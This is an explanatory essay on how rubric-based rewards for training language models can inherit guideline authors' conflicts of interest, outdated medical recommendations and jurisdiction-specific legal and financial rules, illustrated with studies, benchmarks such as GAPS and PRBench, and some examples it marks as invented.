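A physician who wants every warning sign on a rubric may partly be protecting herself from blame, and rubric writers can have other interests too. A cardiologist might advise a company that sells a drug, or run the clinic to which a criterion would send patients. According to a definition in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a conflict of interest exists when an interest "creates a significant risk of inappropriately influencing" someone's judgment, so a person can have a conflict without ever having given biased advice.

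A rubric reward can inherit a conflict of interest from a clinical guideline. For example, a company pays members of a guideline panel, the panel recommends the company's drug, and a rubric author or a language model copies the recommendation into a criterion. The author may have no ties to the company and not know that the panel did. Rubric authors can also have conflicts of their own, through ties to a drug company, a hospital, a guideline body or the developer paying for the rubric.

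### Ties on guideline panels

*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021) reviews 37 studies covering 14,764 guideline authors, 45% of whom had at least one financial tie. The rate ranged from 6% to 100% across studies and was highest in oncology, neurology and gastroenterology. Average payments per author ranged from $578 to $242,300 in the eight studies that reported amounts.

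If each member of a nine-person panel had an independent 45% chance of a conflict of interest, only about one panel in 200 would have none. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) found conflicts among 53% of 254 guideline authors in Denmark, and 43 of the 45 guidelines had at least one author with a conflict. A developer would struggle to build medical rubrics only from guidelines whose authors had no conflicts.

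Many ties also go undeclared. Across the ten studies in the 2021 review that checked, 32% of authors had undisclosed industry payments. *Conflicts of interest are prevalent in clinical guidelines* reports on a study by Mooghali and colleagues of 270 American physicians who wrote guidelines published in 2020. Of these, 37% declared no financial conflict but had received industry payments, and another 8.5% declared less than they had received. Some may have left out payments they considered irrelevant to the topic. Disclosure may be improving in radiology. *Most Financial Conflicts of Radiology Guideline Authors Are Undisclosed* found that the undisclosed share of the money paid to guideline authors fell from 88.6% in 2021 to 56.7% in 2023.

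The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2023 guideline on childhood obesity allowed for weight-loss drugs in some younger children. Undark's *A Question of Conflicts at America's Top Pediatrician Association* (2025) reports that several of its authors had financial relationships with makers of those drugs, which the guideline doesn't disclose. A summary of a BMJ analysis, posted on the HIFA health-information forum, says more than a third of the contributors had undisclosed ties of this kind. A rubric author who copied the recommendation would not have learned about these ties from the guideline.

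### Do ties change recommendations?

A panel's ties don't prove that its advice is biased. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies that compared documents with and without conflicts. A relative risk above 1 means that documents with financial conflicts recommended the drug or device more often.

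| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four types | – | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

For guidelines alone, the interval includes both no association and a 69% increase. The combined result is more precise, but the researchers added that analysis after planning the review, and it mixes editorials with guidelines. They also calculated that nine guidelines with conflicts would contain about one more favourable recommendation than nine without. Together with the relative risk, this implies that about 42% of guidelines without conflicts and 53% of those with them make favourable recommendations.

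The review establishes an association but not its cause. Fifteen of the studies compared documents that might differ in other ways, such as covering different drugs. Companies may also choose to pay experts who already like their products. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low. Other weaknesses could hide part of an effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues point out that 11 studies relied entirely on what authors had disclosed, so some documents counted as free of conflicts probably weren't.

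The estimate for opinion pieces may be the most relevant to criteria written by one person. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that the association is stronger in opinion pieces because their writers have more room for interpretation than a guideline panel does. A physician writing a rubric alone has at least as much room, but the confidence interval for opinion pieces is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

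Bias can also enter before a panel meets. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite another review, which found that industry-funded studies, mainly trials, reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies. A panel with no ties could pass on that bias by accurately summarizing the published trials.

### Interests other than company money

There is less evidence on non-financial interests. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors recommended routine screening 2.10 times as often as those without one (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). The researchers note that radiologists often earn income from screening, so this interest may be partly financial. The urologists who preferred surgery for prostate cancer may also have had a partly financial interest.

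The American College of Physicians (ACP), which writes guidelines for internal medicine, asks its committee members about both financial and intellectual interests. ACP's *Disclosures of Interests* (2026) defines intellectual interests as ideas, activities or viewpoints related to matters such as academic advancement, income from clinical work or standing in the community. Publications and unpaid committee work count too.

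A researcher who has spent decades defending a theory may find it hard to write a criterion that penalizes it. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, written by critics of those guidelines, argues that panelists can also advance their careers by citing their own research. A physician whose hospital runs a large scanning centre might reward referrals for scans out of loyalty to the hospital, even if she earns nothing from them.

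But a developer can't treat every strong belief as a conflict of interest. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that no researcher is free of preconceptions, and a developer hires rubric authors for their professional opinions. The developer would do better to ask about facts that others can check, such as which procedures an author performs for income and which guidelines she helped write.

### Keeping the expertise

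The usual objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that they may know the most. The doctor who ran a drug's main trial may understand its side effects better than anyone else on the panel, but the manufacturer may have paid for the trial. The principles of the Guidelines International Network, an association of organizations that produce guidelines, call for disclosure and limit who may chair a panel or vote, so that a panel can hear from these experts without letting them decide its recommendations.

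At a January 2026 ACP meeting, one committee member had research grants and several recent publications on osteoporosis. Under ACP's *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2026), she could discuss the osteoporosis guideline but not write it or vote on it. ACP's April record describes another member, who was working on a study funded by the company Grail. ACP excluded him from discussion, writing and voting on three topics. The day after his role ended, his conflict rating dropped from high to low and he could participate fully. Ending a role removes the current tie, but the person's opinions may not change that quickly.

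These rules work only if organizations follow them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organizations that required most committee members to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 still produced a guideline that disclosed company ties for most of its committee. *Analysis of Conflict of Interest Policies among Organizations Producing Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021) also found that organizations often break their own policies.

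Single-author rubrics involve no vote from which to exclude a physician with conflicts of interest, because one physician proposes, words and weights each criterion. A developer could apply ACP's approach by having the expert with ties explain the evidence to a physician without ties, who would then write the criterion.

### From a guideline to a rubric

*GAPS* shows how a guideline can become a rubric without a physician writing the criteria. Its creators, who include staff of Ant Group and a Beijing hospital, began with a lung cancer guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. Their system then worked through these steps:

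1. It collected the papers the guideline cites, the papers those cite, and one more layer of citations, then froze the collection.
2. For each test question, a language-model agent specified the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes to search for.
3. The agent searched guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomized trials and observational studies. If it found too little, it broadened the search, for example to other kinds of patients.
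4. It wrote an answer, noted how certain the evidence was, and extracted positive criteria graded by importance and negative criteria graded by danger.
5. It recorded a source for each criterion.

The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. But knowing where a recommendation came from doesn't make it impartial.

Suppose a guideline panel with ties to a manufacturer names the company's new drug as the first choice, although an older drug works equally well. GAPS could make the new drug a "must-have" and also penalize answers that recommend the older one, since its category for suboptimal advice includes recommending a second-line treatment when a first-line one is indicated. The panel's preference would then affect the score twice. The grader would apply the rubric as written, even where a doctor reading the guideline might discount a recommendation she distrusts.

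The frozen collection could make such a bias harder to detect. It excludes papers that cite the guideline, so it can't include a later critique of the panel. The search also starts from references the panel chose, and Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that authors with conflicts may cite selectively. Five senior clinicians' judgments matched GAPS's automated grading 90% of the time, but that agreement can't show whether the guideline was impartial. None of this is evidence that the lung cancer panel was biased.

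Traceability makes bias easier to investigate. A developer could look up which companies paid the panel's members, list every criterion that favours one of those companies' drugs, and compare the list with a guideline from a panel without the same ties.

### Ties among rubric authors

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* had an explicit conflict-of-interest rule for its physicians. They declared potential conflicts involving the models under test, related products and organizations that develop guidelines. A physician with a direct conflict over a criterion took no part in its final adjudication.

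This rule goes further than a general statement that a paper's authors have no competing interests, but it applies late in the process and doesn't stop a physician with a conflict from writing the criterion or checking its evidence. Only two of the 14 clinicians adjudicated disputes, so if one withdrew, the other might have to decide alone. The paper doesn't report how many physicians declared a conflict or withdrew, so readers can't tell how often the rule mattered.

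The declaration about guideline bodies is especially relevant because every medical claim in the benchmark's criteria links to a passage in a particular version of a source. Some criteria also give points for naming a source, most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. If used as a reward, such a criterion would train the model to cite the issuing organization's work. The record for each source includes that organization and the certainty of the evidence, but the paper lists no field for the panel's financial ties. However, the physicians compared guidelines from different regions when several addressed the same question, which could expose a recommendation that only one panel makes.

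Other projects disclose less. The GAPS paper has no competing-interests statement, and ClinConsensus describes its physicians in detail but omits their financial interests. It is plausible that few rubric authors have industry ties, since many are less senior than the specialists who sit on guideline panels, but nobody can check this without declarations.

Payment by a developer raises a different problem from payment by a drug company. If the rubric is for a benchmark, an author who hopes for more work might write criteria that the developer's model already meets. When the rubric is used as a training reward, the developer gains nothing from easy criteria, but it may prefer ones that reduce its legal liability or keep users returning. Payment alone doesn't prove that the physicians who wrote the rubric shared those aims. The developer's interests are more likely to affect the rubric if it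 can reject criteria it dislikes or decide who gets the next contract.

The Publication Plan's *Are conflicts of interest reported transparently in healthcare guidelines* (2024) describes a checklist for guidelines that rubric developers could adapt. It has 18 items on conflicts and nine on funding, including who must disclose, how declarations are verified, and how the organization manages conflicts. A rubric dataset would also need to state who could reject or rewrite an author's criteria.

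### Testing for inheritance in a model

The evidence on guidelines makes it plausible that a model could learn a preference that began with a payment. This remains an inference for any particular model unless a study has measured it.

A small bias among authors might weaken what a model learns without reversing it. Suppose 42% of authors without ties and 53% of those with ties reward recommending a drug, as in the guideline figures, and the rest penalize it. If 45% of authors have ties, about 47% of rubrics reward the recommendation. Under GRPO, most questions would still push the model away from the drug, but less consistently than if no author had ties. A test that checked only whether the advice reversed would miss this.

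To measure the effect, a developer could recruit physicians with and without ties to certain drug companies, matched by specialty, seniority and country. Payment databases would help to verify the ties. Both groups would write rubrics for the same questions, and the developer would train several copies of the same model on each set. New questions would then cover drugs from the companies with ties and comparable drugs from other companies. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

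| Authors of the training rubrics | Recommends drugs from companies with ties | Recommends other companies' drugs |
|---|---|---|
| With ties | 60% | 53% |
| Without ties | 50% | 50% |

The authors with ties produced a model that recommends drugs in general three percentage points more often. It recommends drugs from the companies that paid the authors ten points more often, so seven points are specific to those companies. Even this wouldn't prove that the payments caused the difference, because the companies may have chosen doctors who already preferred their drugs. Independent reviewers would also have to judge whether the extra recommendations were wrong.

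The effect of developer funding would be easier to isolate. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to work under contract to the developer or to an independent body, with the same fee and instructions. They could then train a model on each group's rubrics and compare how often the models refer users elsewhere, add disclaimers or encourage users to keep chatting. To test whether rubrics inherit conflicts of interest from guidelines, researchers could give GAPS two guidelines on the same disease, one from a panel with such conflicts and one from a panel without, and train a model on each resulting set of criteria.

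## What happens when medical standards change?

A guideline panel with no conflicts of interest can still give advice that later turns out to be wrong. If a rubric author has written that advice into a criterion, answers that repeat it keep earning points until someone corrects the rubric.

Medical standards can change when a new treatment replaces one that worked less well. They can also change through a medical reversal, when an accepted practice turns out to be no better than the simpler or older care it displaced, or than doing nothing. After a replacement, the old criterion still rewards helpful advice, and a developer can correct the rubric by giving more points to the new treatment. The developer may need to give the old criterion a negative weight after a reversal, because it rewards something that doesn't work and may do harm.

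### How often do trials overturn accepted practice?

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 that examined a medical practice, 363 tested an established one. Among those, 146 reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered later years of the same journal and added *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. The review collected randomized trials in which an established practice had failed, then dropped 19 because a systematic review contradicted the trial. Of the remaining 396 reversals, systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, while 78 had no systematic review. *The frequency of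 medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* made a similar count for cancer.

| Journals and years | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The first result covers only practices that someone chose to test, although Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) reported it as "about 40% of current medical practices". Researchers have more reason to run a trial of a practice they doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The share also falls by two thirds from the first sample to the third, so developers can't use any of these figures to estimate what proportion of a rubric is wrong. The list of 396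 reversals is more useful because developers can check criteria against it directly.

### How long does a guideline last?

Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, checked 17 American guidelines against newer research and asked members of the original panels whether the guidelines still held. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers reached no conclusion on the last. They estimated that half of the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years.

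If guidelines went out of date at a constant rate, like a decaying radioactive substance, the share out of date after t years would be

1 − 0.5^(t/5.8)

By this formula, 21% of criteria that depend on a guideline would be out of date after two years. That is probably too high for rubrics based on new guidelines. The formula gives 35% at 3.6 years, but only about 10% of the guidelines in the study were out of date by then. They went out of date slowly at first and then faster, perhaps because new trials take several years to finish.

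A guideline can also need an update while most of its recommendations still hold. Among 113 recommendations in Spanish national guidelines, 14% needed updating after two years and 22% after four. But rubric authors don't always work from new guidelines. A guideline that is three years old when the rubric is written will be five years old when the rubric is two, close to the age at which half of guidelines were out of date.

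Some criteria go out of date faster than others. *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) compared the strongest class of recommendations in 11 heart guidelines with the next version of each guideline. According to HCPLive, the next versions kept 495 of 619 recommendations, downgraded or reversed 57 and omitted 67. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014), the odds that a panel would downgrade, reverse or omit a recommendation were 3.14 times as high if it rested on opinion as if it rested on several trials. Some omissions may have been editorial, such as dropping advice that every cardiologist already followed.

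A criterion that one physician wrote from experience probably ages more like the opinion-based recommendations. Criteria with exact numbers may also become outdated. For example, Japan's blood pressure target for older patients changed between its 2019 and 2025 guidelines. The advice to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain should stay valid for longer.

### One recommendation in a reward

Patients who have had a stroke can develop clots in the deep veins of the leg, which may travel to the lungs. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe how national stroke guidelines came to recommend compression stockings to prevent these clots, although hardly any trials had tested them in people with a recent stroke. In 2009 the CLOTS trial tested them in about 2,500 stroke patients. Clots developed in 10.0% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, a difference that chance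 could explain. Adverse events were more common with stockings (5% vs. 1%).

Suppose a physician wrote a rubric in January 2008 for a question about preventing clots after a stroke. The rubric gives 6 points for recommending thigh-length stockings and 14 for other advice that is still sound. A model now writes four answers that each earn those 14 points. The table shows each answer's GRPO advantage if the developer keeps the stockings criterion, deletes it, or replaces it with −6 for recommending stockings and +4 for advising against them.

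| Answer | Left alone | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends stockings | +1 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Recommends stockings but mentions skin damage | +1 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Doesn't mention stockings | −1 | 0 | +0.47 |
| Cites the trial and advises against stockings | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |

The uncorrected reward discourages the best-informed answer as strongly as it discourages the one that doesn't mention stockings. Deleting the criterion stops further harm, but the model keeps whatever habit it has already learned, because every advantage is then zero. Only replacing the criterion trains the model away from the old advice. The new criteria also have to be limited to patients with a recent stroke, because the trial tested stockings only in them.

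### Why a model is harder to correct than a document

A hospital can update its stroke protocol by deleting the line about stockings. A trained model has no equivalent line to delete, because training spread the criterion's effect across a vast number of internal values, or parameters, which also store the effects of thousands of other criteria.

The developer could take a copy of the model saved before the rubric training and retrain it with a corrected rubric. This removes the criterion's influence completely, but the developer has to pay for the whole run again. Continuing from the current model is cheaper, though it may barely work if the earlier training was very successful. The new −6 has no effect when all eight answers in a group recommend stockings, which happens in 92% of groups if only 1% of the model's answers leave stockings out. To avoid this, the developer could first train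 the model to imitate some answers that follow the new advice.

Researchers have also developed ways to edit single facts inside a model. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites this work, along with studies of whether an edit carries over to related questions. An edit about stockings, for example, would also have to change the model's answer when a nurse asks for a care plan without mentioning clots.

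A developer can correct the model fastest by adding the new recommendation to its instructions, without changing its parameters. This works only if the model follows the new text rather than what it learned before.

### Do models repeat superseded advice?

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews, had changed its conclusion. Eight models released between 2023 and 2025 had to answer each question with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They gave the old answer 32% to 41% of the time, but random guessing would match it 33% of the time. A better sign of outdated knowledge is that six of the eight models matched the old conclusions more closely than the latest ones.

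Vladika and colleagues also searched the training text of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, and found that it mentioned older Cochrane reviews more often than newer ones. Older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. A model may therefore have learned to recommend stockings before any rubric rewarded that advice, and deleting the criterion wouldn't undo that learning.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from changes between versions of guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two wrong answers together only 2.9%. If it had been guessing, it would have chosen the two wrong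 answers together about twice as often as the outdated one. The effect of search tools ranged from a gain of about 14% to a loss of about 3%.

Zeng and colleagues ran a test closer to an override. For each of 1,709 guideline revisions, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for a current recommendation. A language model judged the answers.

| | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
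|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Qwen3-4B more often left out part of the change, such as a condition that determines which patients should get the treatment, than repeated the old advice. Only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced that to 4.3%, but the share of answers with the whole change hardly moved (59.3%). Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong.

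An override would probably work better for stockings than for a complicated change in dosing. Qwen3-4B included the whole change for 72.0% of recommendations that a guideline had removed, but for only 41.1% of those it had replaced. However, these studies didn't deliberately train a model to give the old advice, and a model rewarded thousands of times for recommending stockings might be less likely to follow the new text.

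A developer could measure this by training one copy of a model on an outdated rubric and another on a current one, then giving both the updated guideline. Any difference in how often they recommend stockings would come from the reward, since both copies learned from the same text beforehand.

### Keeping a rubric current

Mutisya and colleagues propose dated guideline labels, which would help with revisions as well as with differences between countries. Hisada and colleagues published the history of each Japanese criterion partly to make such updates easier. But someone still has to notice that a guideline has changed, and the guideline itself may lag behind the evidence.

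If a criterion has an expiry date, it stops counting on that date unless a physician renews it, even if nobody has noticed that the standard changed. Shekelle and colleagues recommend reassessing guidelines every three years. On that schedule, the stockings criterion from January 2008 would have expired in January 2011, 19 months after the trial appeared. Most reviews would also find nothing to change, since more than 90% of the guidelines in their study were still valid at three years.

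*When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, by Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), makes the general objection that a fixed date can come too early in a slow field and too late in a fast one. A developer could set shorter periods for criteria based on opinion than for those based on several trials. The developer should also treat expiry as a prompt for review, because simply letting a criterion lapse has the same effect as deleting it.

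The panel behind a living guideline keeps searching for new evidence and revises individual recommendations as it arrives, without waiting for the next full edition. If each criterion links to a recommendation, the developer can immediately identify the criteria that a revision affects. This shortens the delay more than a fixed date does, but only for topics that have such a panel, and the panel may act on a trial that later studies contradict. Frequent changes to a rubric also make benchmark scores from different months hard to compare, so the developer would need to keep each old version. Because retraining after every revision would be impractical, the developer could use overrides for dangerous errors and leave the rest for the next training run.

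A developer can also discard old criteria and have a program write new ones from current evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches selected medical websites, summarizes what it finds and turns it into weighted criteria. This takes about 43 seconds per question. On 254 HealthBench conversations, the generated rubrics covered 50.2% of what the physicians had asked for, compared with 40.8% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without searching.

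Only 29% of the generated requirements matched anything in the physicians' rubrics. The rest may be irrelevant, or they may be sound points that the physicians missed. The comparison can't show which. It also can't show whether the generated rubrics are more up to date, because if a physician's criterion is obsolete and the program writes the correct one, the program loses credit.

It is also unclear how much the retrieved evidence contributed. Coverage of HealthBench criteria fell by only 0.4 percentage points when the researchers removed the step that splits the evidence into single facts, compared with 14.6 points when they removed the step that infers the user's intent from the conversation.

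Chen and colleagues used the rubrics to score and edit answers, not to train a model. Editing with the generated rubrics raised the answers' scores from 59.0% to 68.2%, while editing with the physicians' rubrics raised them from 58.9% to 74.1%. The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because the scores also came from HealthBench's criteria.

A regenerated rubric depends on what the search returns. In the summer of 2009, a search for ways to prevent clots after a stroke could easily have found a dozen pages that recommended stockings and one trial that didn't support them. The guideline revisions that Zeng and colleagues collected would make a good test. A developer could use a normal web search to generate a rubric for each revised recommendation, then count how many criteria follow the new version.

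A developer could also reduce the number of recommendations a model has to memorize. In training, each question would come with a dated guideline, and the rubric would reward applying that version correctly, including its conditions. Some questions would include an older version and others a newer one, so the model couldn't earn the points from memory. When a guideline changed, the developer would supply the new text instead of retraining the model. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that models still need practice at this, even when they are given the current evidence. To check whether the practice carried over, the developer would test the model on guidelines it had never seen in training.

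## How do legal and financial standards differ by jurisdiction?

Legal and financial advice, like medical advice, goes out of date when the rules change, and it can also be right in one jurisdiction but wrong in another. Suppose a company broke a written contract in March 2021 and its customer wants to sue in October 2026. The customer is too late under California law, which generally allows four years, but still has time under English law, which generally allows six. Lawyers in the two places could agree on every fact and still have to give opposite advice, because each legislature has set its own limit.

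A new clinical trial can sometimes show that one of two conflicting medical guidelines is wrong, but no trial could show that California's four-year limit is wrong. Methods for settling medical disagreements can even do harm when applied to legal differences. If a panel had five Californian and four English lawyers, a majority vote would give every user the four-year limit, including those in England. Averaging the limits would give about five years, which is wrong in both places.

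The contrast with medicine is only partial, because authorities also decide which drugs need a prescription, and lawyers in one jurisdiction often disagree about how a rule applies to a case. But a rubric author in law or regulated finance has to know whose rules apply before deciding whether a criterion should add or subtract points.

### PRBench

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) believe their *PRBench* is the largest public rubric collection for law and finance. It has 600 finance tasks, 500 legal tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. The company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write them. Writers of legal tasks needed a JD, the American professional law degree, or a foreign equivalent. Writers of finance tasks needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. All of them also had to pass a résumé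 check and an internal assessment.

Each criterion has a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Its author first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. A critically important criterion, for example, gets 8 to 10 points. Legal authors used the extreme weights more often than finance authors did.

A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked that the criteria followed the writing rules. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria and, if this review covered all the released criteria, disagreed with about 1,180. The 93.9% measures how often experts accepted criteria already written, not how much the criteria they would write themselves would overlap.

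### Do the authors' licences match the questions?

The questions are about 114 countries and dependencies, and 47 US states and territories. The paper doesn't break down the question authors by country or licence, and it doesn't mention a licence among the requirements for them. Someone with a JD degree normally still has to join a state's bar before practising law there.

The 182 authors, who cover two fields, number fewer than two per country even if none is American. One author can also account for many countries, since a single question about a New York company buying firms in Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam would involve four countries. Software assigned the jurisdictions, and a country that a question mentions isn't always the one whose law decides the answer.

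Akyürek and colleagues let rubric authors work only on topics that matched their expertise, but a topic such as corporate tax has different rules in different jurisdictions. A Texan tax lawyer could write a criterion about French tax, and another Texan could approve it. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading in law, points out that writing a rubric determines in advance what will earn credit and who is accountable for that decision. A developer could make this accountability meaningful by reporting the share of jurisdiction-dependent criteria whose author is qualified where the rule applies, and the same share for reviewers.

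PRBench does reduce the risk by encouraging authors to hint at the jurisdiction in the question. In one example, police in New Hampshire arrested a man who had filmed an officer from his driveway, and his lawyer asks how to defend him. The rubric gives 10 points for citing a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New Hampshire, 8 for a state supreme court ruling on intent, and 5 for noting that New Hampshire's wiretapping law differs from that of neighbouring Massachusetts. An author who knew only general American law would probably have missed the last two criteria.

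### Two criteria that fail abroad

PRBench's examples of financial decisions include whether a company should choose last-in, first-out (LIFO) or first-in, first-out (FIFO) for tax reporting. Both are ways to calculate the cost of the goods a company has sold. LIFO treats the newest stock as sold first, and FIFO treats the oldest stock as sold first.

Suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at $10 each, then another 100 at $12, and sells 100 for $15 each. US companies generally follow accounting rules called US GAAP, while companies in many other countries follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS).

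| Method | Cost of lamps sold | Gross profit | US GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFO | $1,200 | $300 | Allowed | Barred |
| FIFO | $1,000 | $500 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weighted average | $1,100 | $400 | Allowed | Allowed |

When prices are rising, LIFO lowers an American company's taxable profit, but a company that uses LIFO on its tax return generally has to use it in its reports to shareholders too. PRBench's definition of financial accuracy includes general alignment with "GAAP or IFRS", so a rubric author could follow it and write a criterion that suits either system.

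The next table shows two invented criteria, one from an accountant in London and one from a lawyer in California, with a fix for each. The lawyer's criterion is about the contract broken in March 2021.

| Original criterion | Correct answer it penalizes | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|
| −8: suggests that the company use LIFO | Advice to an Ohio retailer that reports under US GAAP | −8: suggests using LIFO in accounts that follow IFRS |
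| −9: states that the customer can still sue | Advice to a customer whose claim falls under the English limit | −9: states that the customer can still sue, if California's limit applies and nothing has extended it |

Both repairs make the criterion conditional. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) shows how to write such conditions as branches in a computer program. But someone with the right expertise still has to choose the condition, and the user's country often isn't enough to determine which standard applies. For instance, German commercial law allows LIFO in a company's individual accounts, but a German group can't use it in consolidated accounts that follow IFRS.

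In the contract example, the time limit for suing depends at least on which law governs the contract and where the customer would sue. English courts usually apply the governing law's time limit, while American courts have often applied their own, even to a contract under foreign law. The form of the document matters too, because English law generally allows twelve years for a contract signed as a deed.

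The Californian lawyer's criterion does no harm when applied only to a question about California. But if a developer reuses it for other questions, or condenses many criteria into general principles, as ClinAlign did in medicine, an English customer might give up a valid claim. Applying an English standard in California could lead a customer there to pay for a lawsuit that the court will dismiss.

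### Rules about giving advice

An answer can state the law correctly and still break professional conduct rules. These rules govern who may give advice and what an adviser must tell a client. They bind people and firms, and whether they also bind a chatbot's developer is a separate legal question. Even if they don't, they can influence a rubric, because the experts who write it have spent their careers following them.

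**Investment advice.** In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Brokers may earn commission, but they must disclose conflicts of interest. Investment advisers owe a broader fiduciary duty, a legal duty to serve the client's interests throughout the relationship.

In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Since the end of 2012, British rules have banned advisers from taking commission from product providers on new retail investment advice. The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, requires firms to act in their clients' best interests and to check that recommended products suit them. EU advisers who claim to be independent can't keep commission from providers, but other advisers can under certain conditions.

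American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and many count advice on a person's specific case as practising law. England and Wales reserve a few activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking for a client in most courts, for authorized people. Legal advice isn't one of them, so people without a licence can generally give it, although separate rules cover some subjects, such as immigration.

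These differences can affect criteria about caution, disclosure and referral. The criteria below are invented.

| | An American author's criterion | Problem in England | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | −8: tells a layperson how the law applies to their own case | An unlicensed adviser may generally do this | −8: presents a disputed conclusion about the case as certain |
| Disclosure | +5: warns that an adviser may earn commission on a fund | Providers can't pay commission on new retail advice | +5: suggests asking how the adviser is paid |
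| Referral | +6: tells the user to see a licensed lawyer before doing anything | A trained adviser at a charity may be able to help for free | +6: names the steps that need a licensed lawyer and refers the user for those |

The repaired criteria would also work in the United States. They protect the user from the same dangers but don't depend on which profession is allowed to give the advice.

PRBench's categories allow this conflict. One category rewards applying the law to the user's facts, and another rewards respecting "boundaries on unauthorized practice of law". The two rarely clash when the user is a lawyer, as in the New Hampshire example. But 47% of the legal tasks have a non-expert user, and the rubric's author must then decide how specific the answer may be. A Texan and an English author could reasonably decide differently on the same legal question.

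A chatbot has no licence to lose and may carry no insurance, so an American author might argue that the cautious version is safer everywhere. Those facts are a good reason to penalize false certainty, but a weaker reason to withhold a correct answer from someone who can't afford a lawyer, particularly where a neighbour could legally give it.

### Where other datasets come from

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks, a quarter of them in finance, written by 38 experts from eight countries. No expert could contribute more than five tasks, which limits any one person's influence. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. PRBench's final reviewers rejected 6.1%, but they saw the criteria after others had corrected them, so the two figures don't show which experts wrote better drafts.

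*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts classified their tasks using a US Department of Labor database. The experts' former employers include a few foreign companies, such as Barclays and Samsung, but most of those named are American.

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) worked with 256 experts on tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting. *Xpertbench* (2026) relies more on Chinese expertise; about 61% of its contributors are affiliated with leading Chinese universities and research institutions.

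*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only Chinese law. Every author is a legal practitioner or doctoral student who has passed China's national legal qualification exam, so their qualifications match the law in the questions.

| Dataset | Authors | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 182; no breakdown by country | 1,100, spanning 114 countries and dependencies |
| ProfBench | 38 from eight countries | 80, all in English |
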